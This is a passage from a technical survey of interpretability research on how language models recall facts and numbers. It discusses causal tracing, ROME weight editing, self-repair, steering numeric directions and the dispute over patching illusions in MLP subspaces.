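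Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention block had almost no effect, so the researchers restored windows of ten adjacent layers. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs raised the correct word's average probability by up to 6.6 percentage points, and restoring attention outputs by up to 1.6. Attention mattered more at the final token, where the best window, centred on layer 32, raised the average probability to 16.5%.

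The early site's token position varies less than its layer. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), which traces rules instead of single facts, reports the strongest effects at the last subject token in four other models. In GPT-J, the effects peaked in layers 2 to 4 for formulas and descriptions of a rule, and in layers 13 to 15 for instances of it. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced "Paris" to layer 16 after "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" but to layer 12 after "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of". In *Moir* (2026), the peak in Qwen3 moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning. The position can also change. When GPT-2 XL recalls where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters, the decisive token is in "Mitsubishi", not "Electric".

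The peak alone doesn't show whether the early site holds the subject's identity, which later layers still have to use to look up facts, or the facts themselves. Meng and colleagues addressed this with a freezing test like the ones on the toy adder. They restored the clean state at the last subject token as before, but held every MLP output at that token at its noised value. States restored in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states restored in higher layers kept most of it. Freezing the attention outputs instead produced no such transition. The lower states therefore contain an input that the MLPs still have to process, and the higher states already contain the result. This test is better evidence of where the computation happens than the height of a peak.

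### Which site retrieves the fact?

The top of the late site is necessarily a readout, because restoring the final token's state after the last layer always restores the output.

When the subject comes first in the prompt, the early site can't contain the choice of "Seattle" as the answer. The attention mask prevents later tokens from affecting the state over "Needle", so that state is the same whether the prompt continues "is in downtown" or "was built in". It may contain many facts about the Space Needle, but some later step has to combine the subject with the question.

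*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studied that step in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts for each. The experiments blocked attention from the final position to other positions over several layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the answer's probability by up to 60%, while blocking attention to the other words in lower layers cut it by 35% to 45%. Information about the question thus reaches the final position before information about the subject.

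To see what the subject's state contains, Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to it and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For Joe Montana, GPT-J's list included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". In the upper layers, nearly half of the tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Setting ten consecutive early MLP outputs to zero at that position reduced this share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%. They call the process that adds this subject-related information to the state "enrichment".

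Extraction follows at the final position. In 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, the logit lens ranked the answer first in the output of at least one attention block there, compared with 31.3% for MLP blocks. In the subject states that attention was reading, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average, so the heads do more than copy a word that already ranks highly. The lens is imprecise in lower layers, but a separate intervention also supports the view that enrichment precedes extraction. Giving the attention blocks the subject's states from earlier layers, before enrichment was complete, reduced extraction by up to half.

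The early site retrieves many facts at once, and the late site selects one and turns it into an output token. But some retrieval also seems to happen in the heads that do the selecting, since the weights of a single attention head already linked the subject to the answer in 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early MLPs in GPT-type models but attributes factual recall in Qwen-based models more to attention.

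### Editing weights to test a location

Meng and colleagues tested their map by changing weights. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the second matrix W of an MLP as a memory that turns a key into a value. The key k is the MLP's internal activation at the last subject token, and the value W·k is what the MLP adds to the residual stream. ROME searches for a value v that makes the model give a chosen false answer, then sets

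W(new) = W + (v − W·k)·uᵀ / (uᵀ·k), with u = C⁻¹·k

Multiplying W(new) by k gives exactly v. The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and using its inverse keeps changes to the outputs for other keys small.

In all 7,500 test cases, one such edit to GPT-2 XL made the false answer more likely than the true one. The same was true for 96.4% of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, the model still favoured the true answer in 75.4% of cases. Edits generalised best at the last subject token around layer 18, close to the peak found by tracing, and the researchers took this as confirmation of the tracing result.

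That comparison used averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared individual facts, using 652 that GPT-J knows. They scored each edit by how much it raised the false answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible rise. The correlation between this score and the tracing effect was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The layer ROME edited explained 94.7% of the variance in the score by itself, the tracing effect by itself explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

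These figures partly reflect a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variance must come from the gap between the last layer and the rest, and there were few failures left for tracing to predict. But the ceiling can't fully explain the figures. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing procedures and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. Across all these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. Tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points, even though much of the variance was still unexplained. One of its best results came when they trained the model to give the true answer despite noise on the subject, the condition most like tracing.

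They conclude that tracing finds where the states carry information about a fact, while editing finds where changing the weights can alter the answer. They suggest that an edit at one layer can override the contributions of five or ten other layers.

Later work qualifies this finding but doesn't reverse it. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares tracing and editing results layer by layer in two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. The correlation between them was 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream. Both figures describe profiles across layers, so even the 0.98 is compatible with the finding that tracing reveals little about individual facts. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) uses gradients instead of tracing to choose which layers to edit.

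*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) defends localization but criticizes the usual methods. It reports that methods that trace effects on the output tend to select components that extract and format a fact. Edits confined to the components that look up the fact were more robust to changes in the form of the question. This fits the difference between a readout and a computing site, since blocking one readout leaves the fact available to others.

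In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) adapted alignment training to find the best possible edit at a given location. They found that the best edits at random locations could work as well as training the whole model. A successful edit is therefore little evidence that the edited location had anything to do with the behaviour beforehand. This undermines the use of ROME's success to confirm the map, but it does not affect the restoration and freezing results.

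### Minimal computation paths

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) ask in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* which layers must process the subject before the model can answer. They studied LLaMA 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers) on 2,000 prompts each. Every prompt had a single-token answer that the model predicted correctly.

Their first operation, lock, finds where the processing can stop. It copies the subject's state after layer ℓ into all higher layers at the same positions:

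state(subject, ℓ + k) ← state(subject, ℓ), for every k > 0

Locking the subject's representation at layer ℓ stops later layers from changing it, but other positions can still read it. The goal is to find the lowest ℓ at which the model still gives the correct answer. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the model might output "The" if the representation is locked too early, but it outputs "German" if the representation is locked late enough.

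The second operation, isolate, tests a chosen subset of the layers. It needs a second prompt with a different answer, such as the same question about Bill Gates ("English"). To isolate layers 4 and 8, the software feeds Merkel's clean embedding directly into layer 4 and the output of layer 4 directly into layer 8. In the skipped layers, it replaces the states at the subject's token positions with Gates's, so any later token that attends to the subject there gets Gates's state instead of Merkel's. If the model still outputs "German", it did not need the skipped layers to process Merkel.

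A greedy search combines the two:

1. Use lock to find the last layer that the path may include.
2. From the embedding, make the longest jump that preserves the answer. In the researchers' illustration, a jump to layer 5 gives "English", so the search settles for layer 4.
3. From that layer's output, again make the longest jump that works, here to layer 8.
4. Stop when locking the latest output gives the right answer.

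The researchers call the result minimal because the model needs every layer in it, though a shorter path may still exist. To look for alternatives, they repeat the search without the limit from step 1, so it can use layers up to the top of the model.

| | LLaMA, primary path | LLaMA, alternative | Qwen, primary path | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean layer at which the path ends | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |
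| Mean length, counting the embedding | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
| Paths in which a layer must also pass information to later tokens | 50.1% | 80.6% | 63.8% | 82.4% |
| Answers lost when only the path's final state remains | 44.5% | 76.6% | 56.1% | 76.9% |
| Answers lost when another subject replaces the final state | 99.5% | 95.0% | 99.4% | 94.4% |

The search found a second path for 80.1% of LLaMA's prompts and 82.7% of Qwen's. In about a third of cases, the start of one path also worked with the end of the other. 33.1% of LLaMA's primary paths and 78.6% of Qwen's skipped at least one layer.

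Two thirds of LLaMA's primary paths have no gaps, so "non-contiguous" describes Qwen better than LLaMA. LLaMA's paths skip 0.7 layers on average, so a typical one uses about five of the first five or six layers. The evidence that several layers are involved is stronger than the evidence for gaps, since most paths in both models contain more than one layer.

Lock shows that the subject's own position needs no more processing once the path ends, but it doesn't establish Hochman and colleagues' claim that the attribute is fully available there. Attention heads and MLPs at the final position continue processing, and Geva and colleagues found heads whose weights contain the link from subject to answer. A state that merely identified Angela Merkel could therefore pass the test if later heads supplied "German". Hochman and colleagues tried to detect such an identity by inserting states from the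 path into another prompt to see whether the model would write out the subject's full name. This worked somewhere along the path for only 12.9% of LLaMA's primary paths and 9.1% of Qwen's, but the states could still encode the identity in a form that the model uses and this test can't decode.

The depth of the alternative paths also depends on the method. When the researchers gave skipped layers the latest state from the path instead of Gates's state, the average endpoint of LLaMA's alternative paths moved from layer 13.93 to layer 17.73, while their mean length changed much less, from 9.47 to 8.99. The search also creates conditions that never arise in an ordinary run, so it is unclear whether the model uses these paths without intervention.

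### Do the paths explain why edits work elsewhere?

Hochman and colleagues say their paths may explain the mismatch between tracing and editing. They suggest that because recall takes several steps, an edit can succeed at any necessary step, whether or not the fact is stored there. They did not test this with an editing experiment.

If edits work by changing a necessary step, as suggested, they should work on a fact's path and tend to fail beyond it. Existing results give some reason to doubt this. In LLaMA, primary paths end on average at layer 4.61 of 32, but ROME worked in GPT-J at layers 13, 17, 21 and 25 of 28. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but GPT-J would need far longer paths than LLaMA for all of those layers to be necessary steps.

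Redundancy alone makes it harder to explain why edits succeed. If a second set of layers can still produce "German", changing one layer of the first set should leave a backup in place, so a successful edit has to override that backup too.

The last row of the table suggests a simpler explanation. After the path ends, later tokens still depend on the subject's state, and replacing that state destroys the answer almost every time. The subject's position is then carrying the value, so an edit in a later layer can write a new value there before the final position reads it, even if retrieving the old value didn't require that layer. This is close to the overriding that Hase and colleagues proposed, and it fits the finding by Geva and colleagues that the final position reads the subject in the middle and upper layers. A direct test would edit each fact once on its own path and once outside it,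 in the same model, and compare the success rates.

### Self-repair and the Hydra effect

Backups also distort experiments that remove components. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured each layer's importance at the final position in two ways, using a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family and 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is what a layer's own output adds to the answer's logit through the unembedding. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the researchers replace the layer's output with one from another prompt.

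For most layers, removal changed the output by less than the layer's direct effect. The change should have been at least as large, because removal also deprives later layers of an input. When the researchers knocked out attention layer 18 on one prompt, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. They named this response after the Hydra, the mythical monster that regrew its heads.

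Later MLPs also compensated. In the intact model, many of them lower the logit of the leading answer, and they lower it less when an attention layer that promotes the answer is removed. Suppose an attention layer adds 2.0 to the answer's logit. After its removal, later attention adds 0.8 more than before and later MLPs subtract 0.6 less, so the logit falls by only 0.6. The two responses restore 70% of the loss, about the share that McGrath and colleagues measured in the middle layers.

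McGrath and colleagues found backups in a model trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Dropout is therefore not necessary for backups to develop, though it would be an obvious reason for them.

Later layers can compensate for a change to an earlier one, which is called self-repair. This happens when replacement outputs come from other prompts, as in ordinary component patching, as well as when states are set to zero. Measuring each later layer's direct effect before and after a patch can show whether a small effect is due to self-repair.

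Layers also counteract each other without intervention. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, the two contributions often pointed partly in opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Numbers, dates and punctuation were among the tokens with the most corrections. The second layer also adjusted its correction to the strength of the first layer's output, so it may partly cancel a component patch. However, cosine similarity compares whole vectors, so it cannot show whether a layer removes a numerical value or something else written alongside it.

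### Facts given in the prompt

When the prompt states a fact, the early site at the subject may be absent. In *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, Jumle (2026) gave two small Qwen models prompts such as "My dog's name is Pepper. What's my dog's name?" and measured the answer after "Your dog's name is". The base prompt was identical except that it had "Rocky" in place of "Pepper". Jumle patched states from the Pepper run into the Rocky run and measured the fraction of the logit difference recovered, averaged over seven facts.

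Patching "dog" in the question recovered 0.00 at every layer in both models. Patching the position of "Pepper" recovered 1.00 up to the late layers. The effect dropped sharply at layer 19 of 24 in Qwen3.5-2B. It fell only in the last few layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

Patching the name at the embeddings must give a recovery of 1.00, because the prompts differ only at that position. Recovery stays at 1.00 up to the late layers, which shows that the model reads the name for its answer late. The zero recovery at "dog" is more informative, because that word comes after the name and attention could have copied "Pepper" to it. The successful patch at the name serves as a positive control. Evidently the answer doesn't depend on a copy of the name at "dog", although that position may still hold a pointer to the name.

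Jumle also blocked attention in Qwen2.5-1.5B over windows of five layers. Blocking the answer position from attending to "dog" had no effect. Blocking it from attending to the name had an effect only in the last window, layers 23 to 27, where it removed 0.59 of the benefit of having the fact in the prompt. Jumle attributes the remaining benefit to other tokens that relay the name. The answer position might also have read some of that information directly from the name in earlier layers, which blocking the last window does not prevent.

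The subject's position matters for a stored fact because the weights add information there that the prompt lacks. When the prompt states the fact, as it does with the operands of a sum, the information already has its own position, and attention can copy it from there to later tokens.

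## Birth years and populations: patching a number along a direction

When the recalled fact is a number, an experimenter can try to adjust the answer gradually as well as swap it for another. Years and populations have an order, so a larger shift in the model's state should change the answer more. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) tested this on birth year, death year, population, elevation, latitude and longitude. The experiments used Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters), Falcon 7B and Mistral 7B, which are all old models now.

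### Fitting a direction and shifting a state

The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the model about 1,000 well-known entities per property, for example "In what year was Karl Popper born?". Save the residual vector over the last token of the name, about 30% of the way up the layers, and record the number the model gives, whether or not it is right.
2. Fit a regression that predicts those numbers from the saved states.
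3. For 100 other entities, add a multiple of one fitted direction to the state while the model processes the question.
4. Read the new answer, and repeat with 80 different multiples.

The regression in step 2 is partial least squares (PLS). It takes a matrix X, with one state per row, and the model's answers y, and finds the direction along which the states covary most with the answers, then further directions that explain what is left. Principal component analysis, by contrast, finds the directions in which the states vary most, whether or not that variation is related to the number. In Llama 2 13B, whose states have 5,120 dimensions, seven PLS directions accounted for 91% of the variance in birth years. The figure was between 79% and 84% for the other properties except elevation, where it was 43%. Regressions on shuffled answers found no relationship between the states and the answers.

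The shift in step 3 is

h(new) = h(base) + α·u

where u is a fitted direction and α is the chosen weight. Unlike the patches described so far, this one has no donor prompt, so no second run fixes what the answer ought to become. Heinzerling and Inui made the shift in five adjacent layers and at up to four tokens around the end of the name, partly to overcome self-repair.

The table gives some of Llama 2 13B's answers, with weights scaled to run from −1 to 1. Popper was born in 1902, and Zittau is a town in Germany.

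| Weight | Popper's birth year, direction 1 | Popper's birth year, direction 5 | Population of Zittau, direction 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1880 | 12,000 |
| −0.2 | 1882 | 1882 | 25,000 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 | 40,000 |
| 0.1 | 1902 | 1902 | 10 million |
| 0.3 | 1929 | 1929 | 1.3 billion |
| 0.5 | 1932 | 1964 | 7.5 billion |
| 1.0 | 1941 | 2012 | 7.5 billion |

### An ordered response, but not a linear one

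Heinzerling and Inui scored the response by Spearman correlation, which compares the rank of each weight with the rank of the resulting answer. In Llama 2 13B, the mean correlation was 0.90 for the year a person started work, 0.88 for elevation and 0.84 for birth year, but 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. Elevation was one of the easiest properties to shift even though it was the hardest to read from the states. A regression's accuracy in reading a number is therefore a poor guide to how well a shift along the fitted direction will change it.

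A rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the steps. Zittau has a correlation of 0.98, even though the first step up multiplies the model's answer for its population by 250, and later steps raise it to the population of China and then of the whole world. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the plateaus come from tokenization and from numbers that are common in the training text. The answers for Popper's birth year also stay the same over several steps and then jump. Along direction 1 they reverse, falling to 1619 at a weight of −0.4 and returning to 1888 at −0.8. The answers mostly change in order, but far from linearly, and the direction that predicts birth years best isn't the one that shifts them most smoothly.

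The shifts also changed answers about other properties. Shifting a person's activations along a birth-year direction changed the stated death year, with a correlation of 0.68. Some of this is expected, since people born later usually die later. But in Llama 2 7B, the average correlation was 0.65 for the intended property and 0.53 for the others, so the directions were hardly specific. The 13B model separated the intended property from the others better, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.58.

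Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, looked for the source of these side effects in newer models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. They fitted PLS to one property and tested it on another. A regression trained on the year people started work predicted their birth years better than one trained on birth years. They then measured how well each regression predicted one property with the other held constant. In Llama 3.1 8B, the work-start regression had a correlation above 0.4 with birth year but below 0.2 with the year work started. A direction fitted to one property may therefore mainly carry a related number that the model has learned better.

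### What the response locates

A graded response shows that later computation is sensitive to the direction, but not that the model retrieved the year at that depth. The year may have been in the state since a much lower layer, or the state may hold only a rough period or an identity such as "Viennese philosopher", which later layers turn into a year. Shifting Popper's state toward those of people born later would change the answer in all of these cases.

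Word order makes the broader reading plausible. In "In what year was Karl Popper born?", the word "born" comes after the name, so the state over "Popper" can't depend on it. Takagi and colleagues could also read numbers from states when the prompt was only a name, with an average correlation of 0.74 in Llama 3.1 8B, against 0.82 when the prompt included a question about the property. The model evidently gathers several numerical facts at the name's position even without a question about any of them, much as it gathered football terms for Joe Montana.

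The depth at which shifts work gives only an upper limit on when other positions read the state. Heinzerling and Inui searched Llama 2 7B for the best place to edit, and birth years responded most regularly 20% to 40% of the way through the layers, at the last token of the name and the token after it. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) found a similar limit with questions such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?". They shifted the second person's state along the first PLS direction in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. This flipped birth-year answers more often than a shift in a random direction did, but only in roughly the lower half of the layers. The result matches the toy adder, where changing an operand no longer affects the answer once another position has copied it.

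El-Shangiti and colleagues conclude that the model first extracts both years and then compares them. The random-direction control is evidence that the fitted direction plays a role in comparisons. But their measure counts every changed yes-or-no answer, so it doesn't show whether shifting Messi's represented birth year earlier or later pushes the answer in opposite directions.

*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) sets a stricter test in Llama-2-7B by using a donor again. A subspace patch replaces the base person's value along a single birth-year direction with the donor's. If the base person was born in the 1920s and the donor in the 1980s, the predicted decade should move to the 1980s, and the squared distance from that target measures the failure. The size of the shift is also natural, because it comes from a real person's state. The paper's main finding is that probes trained without regularization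 (a penalty on large weights) tend to pick directions that fail this kind of test. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, report a similar gap between what can be read from the states and what affects the output. They studied a graded quantity in grammar, a verb's preference for one sentence structure over another. Editing that preference changed what the model produced, but related error signals that they could also read from the states had no such effect. The counting experiments below also include a readable count direction that fails to move the answer.

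### How a patch can use an inactive pathway

A patch along a direction can also pass the donor test for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can produce the donor's answer through a component that the model doesn't normally use for the computation.

Their argument needs only two dimensions. Suppose a component holds the pair (x, z). The number x is a person's decade of birth, counted from 1900, but nothing later in the model reads it. The number z is 0 for everyone, although a later layer would add twice its value to the answer if it were anything else. The correct decade r reaches the output by a route that bypasses this component, so

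answer = r + 2z

For a base person born in the 1920s, the component holds (2, 0) and r = 2. For a donor born in the 1980s, it holds (8, 0) and r = 8. Patching the whole component gives (8, 0), but the answer stays at 2. Patching x alone has the same result, and patching z alone changes nothing because z is 0 for both people.

Now patch along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2. The two states differ by (6, 0), which has a projection of 6/√2 on v. The patch therefore adds (6/√2)·v = (3, 3):

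(2, 0) + (3, 3) = (5, 3), so answer = 2 + 2·3 = 8

The answer exactly matches the donor's. The diagonal combines x, which carries information about the donor but doesn't affect the output, with z, which affects the output but carries no information about the donor. Makelov and colleagues call x causally disconnected and z dormant.

An MLP has plenty of room for such combinations. In GPT-2 small, it computes 3,072 hidden values and multiplies them by a matrix that produces 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden values (the matrix's null space) have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find directions that carry the order of the names in the name-completion task. They then removed the part of each direction that the relevant later components can't read. The table shows the average reduction in the logit difference between the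 correct and the wrong name, with the share of answers that flipped in brackets. A reduction above 100% means that the wrong name leads on average.

| What the patch replaces | MLP hidden values, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| Learned direction without its unread part | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |
| Whole state | −8% (0.0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |

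The MLP direction loses most of its effect when its unread part is removed, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the correct answer. The residual-stream direction passes both checks. Makelov and colleagues even found effective directions after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so it is hard to attribute the effect to anything the MLP had learned.

They found the same pattern in facts. Changing activations along certain directions in GPT-2 XL's MLPs could change where the model placed the Eiffel Tower, but the effect disappeared when the directions' unread part was removed. In layers 20 to 35, ROME's weight edits were nearly equivalent to a related change along a single direction, and that change also depended on the direction's unread part. This offers an explanation for why Hase and colleagues could edit facts far from where tracing located them, and it is more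 specific than a chain of necessary layers.

### The reply and what remains in dispute

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept the algebra but reject the word "illusion". They argue that states naturally vary in directions that the next matrix ignores, so even a faithful direction will often have a component that the matrix ignores.

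Their counterexample is the three-unit network on which the two-dimensional example above is based. Here r is a third coordinate, and the output is 2z + r. The faithful direction is (0, 0, 1). But raising r by 2 and lowering z by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so this direction has an unread part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). With a base input of 1 and a donor input of 5, patching along the full direction gives 5, while patching along the remainder gives 1.8. The faithful direction therefore loses 80% of its effect and fails the test.

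That figure depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues patch the subspace it spans, which means scaling the remainder back to length 1, and the output is then 5 again. Only one direction in this small network affects the output, so the misleading diagonal also gives 5 after the same treatment, and the test can't tell the two apart. This is little evidence of how the test would perform on an MLP with 768 outputs.

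The two groups also disagree about the evidence from GPT-2. Wu and colleagues regard a flip rate of 4% as a failure to find anything, and point out that the logit difference can halve when a probability falls only from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components share this signal, so one of them can matter without flipping the answer on its own. Wu and colleagues also object that each direction in the experiments on facts was trained and tested on a single pair, so training may have fitted it only to return the donor's answer. The objection is fair, but it is also another reason to distrust a successful patch of this kind.

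Researchers disagree less about the residual stream. When Wu and colleagues ran their own search there, they flipped 70% of answers, close to the earlier result. Researchers still dispute whether to describe the MLP as taking no part or as containing two effects that normally cancel. In the example above, patching along the opposite diagonal, (1, −1)/√2, would change the answer by −6, while patching along the first changes it by +6. Patching both has zero effect, the same as patching the whole state. Makelov and colleagues think exact cancellation is unlikely in every MLP between two communicating components, but they don't prove it.

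Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn this sum into a general check. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of patching all of it, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the answer in the opposite direction. The usual training objective of distributed alignment search keeps rewarding a larger effect, and on film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B it found a direction with three times the effect of replacing the whole input. When they changed the objective to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared, there and across fourteen models. By this standard, even the effect of the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 is somewhat inflated, at 140.7% against 123.6% for the whole state.

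The birth-year directions are less exposed to this problem because PLS fits them to the variation in the states, not to the success of a patch. It gives no weight to a coordinate that never varies. In the two-dimensional example, PLS would choose x, and patching x does nothing. The shifts are also made in the residual stream. But no donor activation limits their size, and repeating them in five layers can push a state beyond any that the model produces for a real person.

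### Linear, digit-wise and periodic codes

How the model encodes numbers determines which directions can work for patching. Researchers have proposed three encodings, mostly based on studies of numerals in the prompt.

In a linear code, the state moves steadily in one direction as the number grows. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, trained probes for the logarithm of each number in sums with operands of up to ten digits. The predictions for the operands had a correlation above 0.99 with the true values, but fewer than half were within 1% of the number itself. Adding the result probe's direction to the last token's state in layers 14 to 19 of Mistral-7B made the answer larger in 73% of cases. Any larger number counted as a success, so this supports a code for rough size but not for exact values.

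Whole-state patches from the same study suggest that the model also represents digits separately. Mistral reads one digit per token, and a probe on the "7" in "5678" can recover the number so far, 567. In the sum 5678 + 1234, Zhu and colleagues replaced the state at that position with the one from a run whose first operand was 9999. The answer became 6932, which is 5698 + 1234, so the patch had changed only the third digit. If it had carried over the number so far, 999, the answer would have been 11232.

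Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, argue for a separate circle for each digit, with digit t at the point

(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

Probes for these circles recovered all the digits of a number 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. A probe for a single circle representing the whole number succeeded less than 1% of the time. The researchers then gave Llama prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and reversed the state along the two directions of one digit's circle. This moves the digit to the opposite point, five places away, so reversing the tens digit should turn 375 into 325. The result was exactly right in 10% to 15% of cases and close in about half. A linear edit aimed at a particular number was exact in less than 1%. Editing a digit's circle therefore produces exact values more often than the linear edit, but the success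 rate is low enough that the model may also hold the number in other copies or codes, as Levy and Geva acknowledge.

A periodic code repeats at regular intervals as the whole number grows. Its simplest combination with a linear code is a helix:

(n, cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T))

The first coordinate of a helix gives the size of n, and the other two give its position within a cycle of length T. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) describe numbers in three mid-sized models by a generalised helix. They propose that the models add a and b by combining their two helices into one for a + b, as one adds angles on a clock face, and they report interventions that support this.

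Later studies found periodic patterns in many models but disagree about what the patterns establish. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) found them in number embeddings, with one clear exception, OLMo 2 32B. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) went beyond the embeddings and used wave-shaped probes to decode input numbers throughout the layers of six models. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found cycles of length 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model it examined, including classical word embeddings. It also proved that a linear classifier may be unable to separate numbers by their remainder after division by T, even when the cycle of length T is strong. In one LSTM, an older type of network, other variation masked the cycle. A periodic pattern is therefore weaker evidence of a usable code than a successful probe,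 which is in turn weaker evidence than a patch.

Each code requires a different patch. Changing 37 to 47 in a linear code means shifting the state ten units along one direction. In a digit code, it means rotating the tens circle by 36 degrees and leaving the units circle alone. In a helix with cycles of 10 and 100, it means increasing the linear coordinate by ten and rotating the cycle of 100 by 36 degrees, while the cycle of 10 ends where it began. Patching only the linear part of the helix would leave a state whose linear coordinate matches 47 but whose cycles match 37. If later layers read the exact digits from the cycles, the answer may stay at 37 even though the model represents the number at that site.

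A gradual shift causes another problem, because a straight line between two points on a circle leaves the circle. Halfway from digit 2 to digit 7 is the centre, which represents no digit. Two studies found the same problem in other curved representations. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), a model's states encode a bell-shaped distribution of numbers. Shifting the states in a straight line from a mean of 300 toward one of 700 made the predictions too spread out at 500, while shifting them along the curve formed by the model's ordinary states preserved the distribution's shape. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compared straight and curved paths on questions such as "What is four days after Monday?". Following the curve moved the answers through the days in order, while straight paths produced outputs far from the model's usual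 ones.

This could explain some of the jumps in Popper's birth year, but nobody has shown that a name's state uses any of the codes found in numerals. The state over "Popper" may hold only an approximate date, and later layers may supply the digits.

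## Sums of two numbers: separating operands from results

The prompt for a sum states both operands, so an experimenter can choose a donor prompt with different operands but the same result. Stolfo and colleagues used this control on GPT-J to find which components carry the operands and which carry the result. The same control isn't available when a model recalls Popper's birth year, because researchers don't know which internal values it derives the year from.

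### Four sites in GPT-J

Stolfo and colleagues used six question templates for each of the four basic operations, including "How much is 25 plus 7?" and "25 + 7 =". For each template and operation, they sampled 50 pairs of questions that differed only in the operands, 1,200 pairs in all. Two solved examples of the same operation preceded every question. GPT-J still answered only 67.8% of the questions correctly, with accuracy ranging from 82.8% for products to 40.8% for quotients.

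They then patched individual MLP and attention blocks, one token position at a time, and scored each patch by the indirect effect defined earlier.

Patching had large effects at four sites: the first-layer MLP at the first operand, the first-layer MLP at the second operand, attention blocks at the last token in layers 11 to 18, and MLPs at the last token around layer 20. The effects at the operands are unsurprising, because only those tokens differ between the prompts. The order of the sites suggests that early MLPs process each operand in place, attention copies the operands to the last token, and later MLPs there turn them into an answer. Changing the operator instead of the operands produced a similar pattern, except that the early effects were at the operator.

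This map isn't enough to confirm that the components have the suggested roles, because in the toy adder, patching a component changed the answer equally well whether that component copied, added or printed.

### Pairs with the same answer

To separate operands from results, Stolfo and colleagues sampled pairs of questions with equal results, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. The donor's answer and the base's are now the same token. If a patch multiplies that token's probability by x, the indirect effect becomes

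IE = ½ × ( (x − 1) + (1/x − 1) ) = (x − 1)² / (2x)

A patch that leaves the probability alone scores 0, and one that halves or doubles it scores 0.25. When the answers differ, tiny starting probabilities can push scores much higher, so raw effects from the two experiments are hard to compare. A fairer comparison uses the share that belongs to the last-token MLPs in the upper half of the network, which Stolfo and colleagues call relative importance:

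RI = (sum of log(IE + 1) over the late last-token MLPs) / (sum of log(IE + 1) over all MLPs)

| Model | RI, donor with a different result | RI, donor with the same result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 40.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-J, numbers written as words | 27.8% | 4.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 43.2% | 5.8% |
| LLaMA 7B | 36.1% | 7.5% |
| Goat (LLaMA fine-tuned on arithmetic) | 33.5% | 7.4% |

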